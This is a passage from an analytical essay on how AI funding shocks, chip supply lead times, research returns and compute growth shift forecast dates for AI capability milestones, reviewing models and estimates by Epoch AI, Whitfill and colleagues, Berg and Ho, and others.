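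Even with a good estimate of the elasticity, we still need to know three things about the extra money. The first is whether it adds to total investment. When a laboratory announces a $10 billion funding round, some of the investors would otherwise have backed a rival laboratory, and some would have invested the same money a year later. Moving money between laboratories leaves total investment unchanged, but it can still bring a milestone forward because the date depends on the largest training runs. A laboratory with $10 billion can train a larger model than either of two laboratories with $5 billion each.

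Besides frontier training compute, a boom in AI investment pays for start-ups that build products on other companies' models, for salaries, and for the chips that run models for customers. Some of this money returns to frontier developers as revenue, but usually later and in smaller amounts. Total AI investment can therefore rise by 10% while frontier training compute rises by much less.

Finally, the extra spending has to continue, and in a growing industry it also has to grow. To keep compute 5% above a baseline that more than doubles every year, investors must more than double their extra spending every year. If they add the same sum every year, its effect fades almost as quickly as that of a single payment.

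### Chips, power and lead times

Frontier spending has been growing at about that pace. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute rose from around $6 billion in mid-2024 to roughly $13 billion in mid-2025, a factor of 2.2. This matches the growth in global AI compute that Europe 2031 reports. Frontier training compute has grown faster, fivefold a year, partly because developers have devoted a rising share of their chips to training. In 2025 Epoch AI expected that this could continue until 2026 or 2027. After that, training compute can't keep outgrowing the stock of chips.

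These rates are higher than those Davidson expected even after the wake-up. His figures for chip spending and FLOP per dollar together imply that the world's computing power grows about 1.6-fold a year. The comparison is rough because he counts all chips, and AI has been taking a growing share of them. Still, a modeller starting from today would probably place the wake-up in the past and represent new attention as a change in future growth.

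Whether more money can buy more compute depends on the supply of chips. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson thinks that after the wake-up, the world's compute is limited by the speed of chip design and production rather than by buyers' willingness to pay. He therefore treats "spending on FLOP" as roughly the number of chips in the world and ignores the price rises that extra demand would cause. Raising that input by 5% adds 5% more chips, which in reality might cost far more than 5% extra.

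A frontier developer can also get more compute by outbidding other buyers, even when chip production is fixed. Davidson estimated in 2022 that the largest training run could grow 1,000- to 10,000-fold before it used a tenth of the world's yearly computing capacity, and that this potential growth would shrink to 10- to 100-fold by 2030. While such growth remains possible, extra money can speed up frontier training even if the world produces no extra chips, though other buyers then get fewer.

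New supply takes time, and the time grows with the size of the project. Epoch AI estimates these lead times, counted from the plan to the deployment of a new model:

| Compute investment by one developer | What it has to wait for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About half a year |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
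| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre and its power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building an advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Power is one source of delay for larger data centres. xAI's Colossus, the largest AI supercomputer when Epoch AI wrote, needed about 300 megawatts. A data centre ten times as large needs several gigawatts, and the largest American power plants have taken two to six years to build. Equipment for chip factories, mostly from the Dutch company ASML, takes 12 to 18 months to arrive.

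Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of lead time. A spending shock therefore cannot bring forward a milestone that would arrive before the new capacity, except by moving existing chips between users. If investors get excited today and pay for a $20 billion data centre, the models trained there will appear in 2028 or 2029.

Lead times also affect how fast compute grows. Epoch AI expects investors to scale up about tenfold at a time, waiting to see what each step earns before starting the next. The longer each step takes, the longer they wait. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025. If that grew 2.2-fold a year, it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI's best guess, which includes these delays, is around 2035.

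That later date implies average growth of about 1.5-fold a year. If training compute slows to the same rate, a lasting 5% increase moves arrival about six weeks earlier in the compute-driven limit. The bottleneck makes extra compute hard to buy, but it also slows growth, so a given percentage increase moves the arrival date further.

The estimate could be too pessimistic. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, a project that usually takes one to two years, and companies can apply for permits before they have the money. Epoch AI grants that the effect of scale on lead times may be only half as large. Investors might also find ways to judge returns before a model is on sale. An event that reveals AI's commercial value, such as a surprisingly successful product, could then bring the decision to build forward by months, but construction would take as long as before.

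### From dollars to FLOP

To see how much of a sum of money is left after these steps, suppose frontier developers together spend $30 billion a year on chips and an event attracts $1 billion of new investment. *GATE* gives $30,000 as the price of Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or 3 × 10²² FLOP a year. Newer chips do more per dollar, but that doesn't affect the percentages. The supply response uses the adjustment costs from the earlier illustration, where 1% more spending buys 0.58% more compute. The other shares in the table are also assumptions.

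| Step | Assumption | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| New investment | None | $1 billion |
| Additional money | 40% would have gone to AI anyway | $600 million |
| Money for frontier chips | Half pays for staff, products and serving customers | $300 million |
| Extra chips | 1% more spending buys 0.58% more chips | 5,800 chips, worth $174 million at the old price |
| Useful compute | The chips run at 30% of full speed | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year |

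The $300 million is 1% of what the developers already spend. Chip prices rise by 0.42%, and because the developers pay the higher price on all their chips, the increase uses up $126 million of the new money. Without the price rise, the $300 million would have bought 10,000 extra chips.

If the 0.58% increase lasts and compute grows fourfold a year, the milestone comes 20 hours earlier if software progress is independent of compute and 37 hours earlier if compute drives it. Counting the whole $1 billion as chips at the old price would give five to nine days, about six times as much. Most of that difference comes from assumptions about where the money goes, which nobody can determine from a funding announcement.

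The shift also depends on the supply response, which changes over time. The response may be close to zero in the first months, when factories are already running at full capacity. The developers then get extra chips only if other buyers give them up, and the world's total compute doesn't change. Over several years, as new factories open, the response could approach one, which would raise the shift to between 35 and 63 hours.

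But the increase lasts only if the investors keep paying. If frontier spending grows 2.2-fold a year, they need to spend $660 million on chips in the second year and about $1.5 billion in the third to keep the developers 1% ahead. If they pay only once, about half of the extra capacity is left after two years of depreciation, while yearly purchases have grown almost fivefold. Relative to those purchases, the extra capacity is then about a tenth of what it was at the start.

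## Returns to research: how extra compute changes software

The independent-software and compute-driven limits bound how much software improves when extra compute allows more experiments. Modellers use an equation that relates software efficiency to research input to estimate where the actual improvement falls between these bounds, and how long the gain from a temporary increase lasts.

### The ideas-production equation

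The economist Charles Jones proposed the equation in 1995 for productivity in the whole economy, and forecasters now apply it to algorithms:

**dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × E^λ**

Here A is software efficiency, dA/dt is how fast it improves, E is research input, and θ is a constant that depends on the units. For now, E includes only experiment compute.

The exponent λ describes how well research runs in parallel. If λ is 1, twice the input produces twice the progress. Modellers usually set it lower, because teams duplicate each other's work and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. With λ at 0.5, twice the input produces only about 1.4 times the progress.

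The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, which AI researchers can do only once, and the next improvement takes more work. If β is 0.5, each doubling of software efficiency divides the percentage growth from a given input by 1.4.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth of software, θ × E^λ / A^β. This stays constant only if E^λ grows as fast as A^β. In logarithms, E^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of input, and A^β at β times the growth rate of software, so

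**growth of software = (λ/β) × growth of research input**

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research. If it is 1 and research input triples every year, software efficiency eventually triples every year too. A lasting 5% rise in input eventually leaves software about 5% × λ/β better than in the baseline run. When experiment compute is the only input, λ/β therefore equals s, the percentage by which software eventually improves when compute rises by 1%. Whitfill and colleagues base their time-horizon forecasts on this version of the equation.

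### What a one-year pulse leaves behind

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, solve the equation by adding up research over time:

**A(t₂)^β − A(t₁)^β = βθ × ∫ E^λ dt, from t₁ to t₂**

So A^β rises in proportion to cumulative research, with each moment's input discounted by λ. A pulse adds a fixed amount to that total, and this amount becomes a smaller share of the total as research continues.

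Suppose λ and β are both 0.5, research input and training compute have long been tripling every year, and research input is 5% higher for one year.

1. After the discount for parallel work, 5% more input produces 2.5% more research that year (√1.05 = 1.025).
2. That year accounts for 42% of all research to date, since the total grows by a factor of √3 a year and 1 − 1/√3 = 0.42.
3. Cumulative research is therefore 1.04% higher when the pulse ends.
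4. With β at 0.5, A is proportional to the square of cumulative research, so software efficiency is 2.1% higher.
5. Effective compute grows ninefold a year, and at that rate it grows 2.1% in about three and a half days.

Six years later, cumulative research is 27 times as large. The extra research is now 0.04% of the total, software is 0.08% better than in the baseline run, and the arrival date shifts by about three hours. A lasting 5% rise in research input would eventually have shifted the date by eight days through its effect on software.

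How fast the lead fades depends on λ. The returns to research are 1 in every row of this table:

| λ and β | Date shift when the pulse ends | Six years later | Time for the lead to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 days | 11 minutes | 8 months |
| 0.5 | 3.5 days | 3 hours | 15 months |
| 0.2 | 1.6 days | 10 hours | 3 years |

A low λ makes the pulse less productive at first, but later research also accumulates more slowly, so more of the lead remains. The last column also shows how long a lasting rise in input takes to have half its full effect on software. Whitfill and colleagues say this adjustment takes on the "order of months", which fits a λ near 1. If λ is 0.2, a lasting increase takes several years to have its full effect.

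We can estimate only the ratio λ/β from steady growth. When input and efficiency both grow exponentially, a high λ with a high β fits the data exactly as well as a low λ with a low β. Erdil and colleagues show that in the US economy from 1948 to 2014, research input and productivity rose together so closely (a correlation of 0.974) that 67 yearly figures carry about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent ones would. We therefore know less about how quickly the effect of a pulse fades than about what a lasting increase achieves.

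The three-hour shift includes only the better algorithms from one year of extra experiments. If training compute is also 5% higher during the pulse, a milestone reached in that year comes another eight days sooner. The developer may also keep using the chips for experiments after the pulse. If the chips lose 30% of their capacity a year, as in GATE, the shift after six years rises from three hours to between seven and eight hours. Follow-on investment could have a far larger effect than either. If the pulse persuades investors to keep spending 5% more, it becomes a level shock and its effect doesn't fade.

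### Researchers as well as compute

Experiments also need people to think of them. The simplest way to combine the two inputs is a Cobb-Douglas function:

**research input = (experiment compute)^ε × (researchers)^(1−ε)**

With this function, 1% more compute raises research input by ε%, and 1% more researchers raise it by (1 − ε)%. In a competitive market, a developer that minimizes its costs will spend a share ε of its research budget on compute. If compute added more research per dollar than people did, the developer would move money from salaries to chips until the last dollar spent on each added the same amount of research.

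This lets forecasters estimate ε from a budget. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) start with OpenAI's 2024 spending of $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries. Compute's share of that total is 59%. Counting only research staff, and including their equity and a broader set of research costs, raises the share to about 75%. They settle on 67%.

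They then estimate the returns to research by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input. From late 2022, OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold. Weighted by their shares, these imply that research input grew 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year, so the returns to research are 0.95.

Compute contributes 0.67 of that, which makes s about 0.64. Whitfill and colleagues use both figures in their appendix but assign the 0.67 to researchers, which gives an s of only 0.3. The mix-up has a modest effect on dates. If compute grows fourfold a year and software threefold, a lasting 5% rise in compute moves the arrival date by 12 days with the corrected s and by nine days with theirs.

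### Estimates of the returns to research

Dividing growth rates needs very little data, but it assumes that both rates have been steady for long enough. Erdil and colleagues checked the method on Stockfish, an open-source chess program with unusually good records. Its developers log how many tests they run each day and measure every new version's strength, which gave 255 data points on efficiency between 2013 and 2024. Efficiency grew 55% a year and testing grew 23%, so division gives returns of 2.4. A statistical model of the whole series that allows for sudden jumps, like the one in 2020 when Stockfish adopted a neural network, gives 0.83.

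Part of this threefold gap probably comes from the slow growth of testing. With the fitted λ of 0.39 and input growing 23% a year, software takes about eight years to get halfway to steady growth, so Stockfish may never have come close to it. AI research input grows much faster, so division should be less misleading there.

Stockfish also provides the best available evidence that research input has any effect on progress. A model in which testing has no effect fits the Stockfish data significantly worse (p = 0.004). For the US economy, Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that research input had no effect. Even for Stockfish, they warn that causation might run the other way, if volunteers run more tests when progress looks promising.

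For each of four other kinds of software, they had only an average growth rate, which they combined with deliberately vague prior assumptions. They measured research input by the number of people who had published papers in each field. Ho and Whitfill later applied the same method to language models, using the number of papers as the input.

Tadepalli's estimate, from October 2026, also divides software growth by input growth. It measures software by the efficiency of running a model, because Tadepalli wants to know how much work automated researchers could do on a fixed number of chips. The main evidence is the rate of decline in the compute needed to reach a given score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Tadepalli infers this rate from the prices of open-weight models, pools it with three estimates from training, and finds that efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year. Staff at frontier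 laboratories grew 2.4-fold a year, which gives returns of 1.07. This input leaves out experiment compute. If experiment compute made up two thirds of the input and grew 3.3-fold a year, the same software growth would imply returns of 0.85.

| Estimate | Software | Research input | Returns | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess (Stockfish) | Tests per day | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) |
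| Same | Computer vision | Authors | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 (90%) |
| Same | Reinforcement learning | Authors | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 (90%) |
| Same | Solvers for logic problems | Authors | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 (90%) |
| Same | Linear programming | Authors | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) |
| Same | Language models | OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.95 | None given |
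| Tadepalli | Language models, mostly when running | Laboratory staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 (95%) |

For language models, the choice of input alone moves the estimate from 0.95 to 1.89. Both inputs are incomplete. Papers on language leave out ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in today's language models, which owe much to work on computer vision. OpenAI's staff and compute leave out what the company learns from academic research. Ho and Whitfill think that academic inputs have grown more slowly than the laboratories' own. If so, including them would lower the measured growth of research input and raise the estimated returns.

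Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate a median of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Their figure covers only the part of the returns that comes from labour, so it isn't directly comparable with the rest of the table, though the values look similar. They ask how fast software would improve if AI did all the research and compute stopped growing. They start from 1.4 for computer vision and double it, because better training also makes each AI researcher more capable. They then raise the figure to 4 to account for techniques applied after the main training run. They lower it to 3 because experiment compute would no longer grow, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick the easy gains that appear at each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns probably worsen over time.

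The two reductions for fixed compute do not apply to a study of a boom in AI investment, since compute is growing. The doubling for more capable AI researchers does not apply either, unless AI already does much of the research. So 1.2 is close to the other estimates partly by coincidence.

The reduction for hardware scale does reveal a problem with all the estimates for language models. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that part of the measured gain comes from scale and not from new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and colleagues' rates of progress as 1.5-fold a year for small training runs and 2.5-fold at the frontier. If only the first rate reflects new research, and the rest of the frontier gain follows automatically as training runs grow, the returns to research are less than half of what the frontier rate implies. The lead that a pulse leaves behind is also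 less than half as large, because the gain from scale ends when the extra compute does.

The disagreement matters almost as little for a lasting rise in compute as it does in the compute-driven limit. In the table below, compute is two thirds of research input and grows 3.3-fold a year, while the number of researchers grows 2.5-fold, so research input grows about threefold a year. The software growth rates are among those Cunningham and colleagues list.

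| Software growth per year | Implied returns to research | Date shift from 5% more compute | Date shift from 5% more researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 0.37 | 14 days | 1.4 days |
| 2.5× | 0.83 | 13 days | 2.3 days |
| 3× | 1.00 | 13 days | 2.6 days |
| 10× | 2.09 | 12 days | 3.6 days |

When returns to research are higher, extra compute improves software more. But software is also improving faster anyway, so each percentage gain brings the arrival date forward by less. For compute, these two effects almost cancel, so its effect on the date depends little on the returns. Extra researchers don't directly affect the size of training runs, and their effect on the date depends much more on the returns.

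### Whether money or talent moves the date

The Cobb-Douglas function keeps compute's share of research at two thirds however plentiful chips become. That is convenient, but there is no strong reason to believe it. A CES function lets the share change:

**research input = [γ × (compute)^ρ + (1−γ) × (researchers)^ρ]^(1/ρ)**

The weight γ sets the relative importance of the two inputs, and ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a developer that minimizes its costs uses σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is zero, research requires compute and researchers in fixed proportions, so extra compute is useless without more people. When σ is 1, the function is Cobb-Douglas, and when σ is above 1, either input can largely replace the other.

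When the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers (σ) is below 1, the scarcer input limits research output. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, illustrates this with σ at 0.83 (ρ = −0.2). If compute stays fixed, adding researchers can raise research output to at most about 32 times its starting level. The same limit applies to adding compute while the number of researchers stays fixed.

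A 5% change in compute comes nowhere near such a ceiling. Its immediate effect depends only on compute's current share, whatever σ is. But compute has been growing faster than staff, and σ determines what this does to the share. Suppose compute's share is 67% today, and compute and staff keep growing 3.7-fold and 2.3-fold a year, as at OpenAI:

| σ | Compute's share after five years | Extra research input from 5% more compute |
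|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 0.9% |
| 0.83 | 56% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 67% | 3.3% |
| 2.58 | 89% | 4.4% |

In the first row, researchers have become the bottleneck after five years. An event that increases the number of talented people in AI by a given percentage would then improve software more than one that increases compute by the same percentage. In the last row, research depends almost entirely on compute.

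*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the source of the σ of 2.58, the first estimate for AI laboratories. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of wages, headcounts, compute prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the laboratories responded by using far more compute per employee. In their basic model, this implies that compute easily replaces researchers.

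The second model assumes that useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. The research input is the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute, times a constant for how well small experiments predict large ones. The cost of such an experiment has risen faster than wages. The estimate of σ drops to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so experiments and researchers can barely replace each other.

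Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with other samples and methods. For the years since 2020 alone, the basic model gives 1.49, and with a different calculation of compute prices it gives 0.89, slightly below 1. The second model's estimates are all near or below zero.

That consistency is weak evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no separate data on research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every laboratory in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Once they control for training compute, research compute can't vary, and only variation in headcount is left to explain. The estimate near zero therefore can't show how laboratories trade off experiments against people. The one-third figure is also doubtful, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and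 10% to final training runs.

Theory also gives a reason to doubt a σ of zero in the second model. If research and training compute always grow together, the number of near-frontier experiments never rises. If inputs must also be combined in fixed proportions, total research input would have stayed flat for a decade, and software could have kept improving at a steady rate only if ideas do not get harder to find.

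The idea behind the second model could still be right with a higher σ. If it is, extra compute would move the arrival date less. Suppose an investor gives a laboratory 5% more compute for both research and training. Each experiment now has to be 5% larger, so the laboratory can run only as many as before, and its software improves no faster. With compute growing 3.3-fold a year and software threefold, the arrival date moves by eight days instead of 13. To speed up software, the laboratory would have to move compute from training to experiments, hire more researchers, or get better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones.

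The ideas-production equation also has no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it implies that with enough input, software could improve a thousandfold in an afternoon. Ho and Whitfill object that researchers still have to wait for experiments to finish, and that some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Leaving out these constraints hardly matters for a 5% change, but it makes the equation unreliable for a sudden tenfold increase in funding.

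Ho and Whitfill propose testing the role of compute directly by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much the researchers improve their algorithms. Testing whether the improvements still work at the frontier would take enough compute for a frontier training run, which only a few organisations have.

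## Simulations of slower and faster compute growth

Two published studies simulate large changes in the growth of compute instead of a 5% change in its level. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker ask how much later AI will reach long time horizons if OpenAI's compute growth slows as its own budget implied in 2025. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, ask how much sooner a huge training run could happen if the US government pooled the country's AI chips. Neither study models AI speeding up its own development.

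### Time horizons when compute slows

Whitfill and colleagues assume that time horizon depends only on effective compute. In terms of growth rates (on a logarithmic scale), this gives

**growth of time horizon = η × (growth of training compute + growth of software efficiency)**

where η is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. In their version of the ideas-production equation, software grows at r times the growth rate of experiment compute, where r is the returns to research. If a company divides its compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, both grow at the same rate g, and

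**growth of time horizon = η × (1 + r) × g**

The model so far allows η to take any value and to fall as models get larger. Whitfill and colleagues use historical data to constrain it. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and OpenAI's compute both grew at roughly steady rates, which in this model is only possible if η stayed constant. If it remains constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

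The forecast uses the product η × (1 + r), which is past time-horizon growth divided by past compute growth, so it doesn't need separate values for η and r. For OpenAI this ratio is close to 1, meaning that the time horizon has roughly tripled when compute has tripled. Whitfill and colleagues also estimate η separately, at 0.45, by comparing models of different sizes in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. At that value, doubling the time horizon takes about 4.6 times as much effective compute. The same figures imply that software efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 2-fold to 37-fold.

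Whitfill and colleagues built the compute series from the tax filings of OpenAI's nonprofit and Epoch AI's data on the company's spending. They counted compute for training and experiments but not for serving customers. For 2024, Epoch AI cites reports of $3 billion for training, $1 billion for research and $1.8 billion for running models. Whitfill and colleagues converted dollars to FLOP by estimating which chips OpenAI used, what they cost and how fully the company used them. They admit this conversion involves guesswork.

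For the years to 2030, the simulation uses OpenAI's spending projections, which The Information reported in September 2025. After that, it assumes compute grows at its 2029–2030 rate, and it assumes FLOP per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 pace. The slowdown on this path begins around 2028.

The slower compute growth in OpenAI's plan delays the one-month time horizon by four years at 50% success, from 2029 to 2033, and by seven years at 80%. These delays are relative to a baseline run that continues the old trend. With OpenAI's plan as the baseline instead, the same comparison shows how much sooner the milestones would arrive if someone paid to keep compute growing at the old rate.

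### Why stricter milestones slip further

A rough reconstruction with round numbers shows where the delays come from. GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*, citing METR's results). A working month is about 167 hours, so GPT-5 was 6.2 doublings short of a one-month horizon at 50% success and 8.6 short at 80%. The reconstruction assumes that the time horizon doubles every seven months until the start of 2028, and that growth then falls to a quarter of its old rate.

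| One-month time horizon | Old trend continues | Growth falls to a quarter in 2028 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | Early 2029 | Late 2032 | 3.6 years |
| 80% success | August 2030 | Mid-2038 | 8 years |

These delays are close to the study's four and seven years. After the slowdown, each doubling takes 28 months instead of seven, so every doubling still needed at the start of 2028 adds 21 months of delay. Reaching the 80% milestone takes about two and a half more doublings than reaching the 50% one, all of them in the slow period. A longer time horizon at the same success rate is also delayed more, because it requires more of these slow doublings.

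The delay is therefore sensitive to how far along AI is when the slowdown begins, which forecasters know less well than the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to include uncertainty in human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, in either direction. In the reconstruction, an error that large moves the arrival date on the old trend by about eight months, and changes the delay by about two years if the milestone still falls after 2028.

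Whitfill and colleagues don't report the effect of a small, lasting rise in spending, but it can be calculated from their model using the formula for the compute-driven limit, because all software progress in the model comes from compute. If OpenAI's compute and the time horizon both double every seven months, or grow about 3.3-fold a year, 5% more compute brings a milestone forward by 15 days. When compute growth falls to a quarter of that rate, the shift approaches 60 days.

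Whitfill and colleagues released a web app that lets users try other spending paths, with compute entered in FLOP or in 2025 dollars. The forecasting equation turns growth in compute into growth in time horizon, so only the path's growth rates affect the forecast date. Raising every value on the path by 5%, including the starting year's, leaves those rates and the date unchanged. To simulate a spending shock, the user has to keep the starting value fixed and raise the later ones.

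### How sturdy the delay is

The main model leaves out human researchers, but an appendix adds them, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, because the staff still grows at the old rate and continues to improve the software. This calculation contains the mix-up between the shares of compute and labour described earlier, and correcting it brings the result closer to 50%. Whitfill and colleagues point out that hiring would probably slow along with compute, since the same investors pay for both. If growth in both halves, time-horizon growth also halves, as in the main model.

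Another appendix drops the assumption that training and experiment compute grow at the same rate. The error from this assumption depends on how much the two rates differ. Suppose total compute grows 3.3-fold a year, 90% of a company's research and development compute goes to experiments, the returns to research are 1, and training compute grows 20% a year faster than experiment compute. The time horizon then grows only about 6% faster than the simple equation implies.

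The result is much more sensitive to η. Letting η fall as compute grows delays the one-week time horizon by seven years. Whitfill and colleagues therefore treat their main estimates as a lower bound if returns to compute are diminishing and an upper bound if they are increasing.

The simulations' largest omission works in the other direction. The model rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems make runaway progress by improving AI without needing more chips. If that were possible, slower compute growth would matter far less. The four- and seven-year delays therefore assume that no such singularity happens first.

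### A US national project

In November 2024, a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. Berg and Ho estimate how much such a project could increase the size of training runs. They imagine a project started by the government that brings private AI chips under one organisation and spends the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at their peaks. At today's GDP, those shares come to about $122 billion and $244 billion a year.

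They use the higher figure for their calculation, which covers three years of spending:

| Step | Assumption | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | Apollo's share of GDP | $244 billion |
| Money for hardware | 80% | $195 billion a year |
| Three years of purchases | FLOP per dollar improves 30% a year | As many FLOP as $779 billion buys in the first year |
| Peak speed | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar | 1.7 × 10²² FLOP per second |
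| Simpler arithmetic | 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, twice as fast | 3.4 × 10²² FLOP per second |
| Useful work | 40% of peak speed | 1.4 × 10²² FLOP per second |
| Length of the run | 100 days | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

Spending the Manhattan Project's share of GDP would buy half as much compute, about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If compute grows fourfold a year, it makes up that difference in only six months.

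Berg and Ho's other method starts from the chips American buyers are likely to own anyway. They extend Nvidia's revenue trend, multiply by the US share of AI compute and allow for depreciation. This gives average hardware costs of about $230 billion a year, and the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips by the end of 2027. They say 100 days on these chips would yield about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. With the 40% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic from the table, the total would be closer to 1.9 × 10²⁹. Their headline figure is 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, about 500 times the largest training run they knew of in July 2025.

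They describe this as around two years ahead of schedule. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the compute used in the largest runs grows fourfold a year from there, it reaches 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in autumn 2029, nearly two years after the project would. At the fivefold annual growth given in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, it reaches that level in late 2028, and the project's lead shrinks to about 11 months.

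The two budgets are similar, at $244 billion and $230 billion. The project spends roughly what private companies would have spent on American AI hardware anyway, so it creates hardly any new compute, and its lead comes from how it uses the chips.

Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would give the project four to five times the compute of the largest developer, or about a year of growth, even if it used the same fraction of its chips for its largest run as developers do now. The rest of the two years has to come from using a larger fraction. In the calculation, every chip works on a single run for 100 days, with none left to serve customers or run experiments.

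### Power, prices and steps that take time

Berg and Ho expect power to be manageable. They estimate that 27 million H100 equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average demand of 5.7. American companies planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could speed up construction using the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its own orders first. It could also expand the large data centre sites in Abilene and Homer City and take power from nearby plants. The power plants would cost about $8 billion, which is little compared with the cost of the chips.

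The 7.4-gigawatt estimate may be too low. With the figures Berg and Ho give for an H100 server, 27 million H100s would draw about 38 gigawatts, including overhead. They reduce this by assuming that chips become 40% more energy efficient each year, and they also list 40% utilisation among their assumptions. But a chip that does 40% of its maximum arithmetic doesn't necessarily draw only 40% of its maximum power, because it also uses energy while moving or waiting for data. If they multiplied power by 0.4, removing that factor would raise the requirement to as much as 18.5 gigawatts. The planned gas plants would not cover that, so power could become a bottleneck.

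The simulations leave out price effects, which matter most if the government's money adds to private spending instead of replacing it. Spending would then double, while the supply of chips takes years to expand. If the project had to pay 50% more per chip, its budget would buy a third less compute, which would shorten the lead by about three and a half months at fourfold annual growth. If prices doubled, the lead would shrink by six months. A war over Taiwan could prompt a national project, but it might also make chips unavailable at any price.

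Money helps least with work that has to be done in sequence. Before a very large run, developers test their methods at intermediate sizes, and each test takes time. Berg and Ho suggest that this partly explains why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more human effort than expected. The project they describe would have to grow training runs by nearly three orders of magnitude in two and a half years. If the preparatory runs took an extra year, the project would lose half of its two-year lead, regardless of how many chips it had.

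### From a compute date to a capability date

Whitfill and colleagues estimate when AI will reach a given capability, while Berg and Ho estimate when someone could carry out a training run of a given size (a compute date). A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the end of 2027 would use 2027 algorithms, but a run of the same size two years later could use better ones. The later model would be more capable, so bringing the run forward by two years brings capabilities forward by less than two years.

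To estimate how much less, suppose again that training compute grows fourfold a year and software efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows twelvefold a year in the baseline. A project two years ahead in compute has 16 times the baseline's training compute. If the project doesn't change software progress, its effective compute is also 16 times as high, and the capability date moves earlier by ln 16/ln 12 = 1.1 years, or about 13 months. By the same calculation, the one-year gain from pooling shrinks to less than seven months.

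Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of η gives almost the same answer. With software unchanged, 16 times the compute makes the time horizon 3.5 times as long. That is 1.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the old pace of one doubling every seven months.

In the compute-driven limit, better software would close the gap between 13 months and two years, but only if experiment compute had also been 16 times as high for long enough to produce the better algorithms. Pooling doesn't increase the country's total experiment compute. It may still help research by letting teams that used to keep secrets from each other share results and stop repeating each other's work. But using every chip for the main run would also stop most experiments for over three months. The 13-month figure therefore seems a better starting point than two years.

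The capability date also depends on how much effective compute the milestone requires. If it requires less than ordinary developers will have by the end of 2027, they could reach it before the project's large run finishes, in which case the run would not move the date. If it requires more than the project's first large run provides, the project has to keep growing. But a country can pool its chips only once, so after that the project's compute can grow only as fast as the chip supply, unless it lengthens its training runs.

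### The assumed paths and what happened by late 2026

OpenAI raised its spending plans soon after Whitfill and colleagues used them. In the third quarter of 2025, the company expected to spend over $9 billion on training that year and up to $19 billion in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*. By early 2026, it expected to spend $32 billion that year and about $65 billion in 2027, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*.

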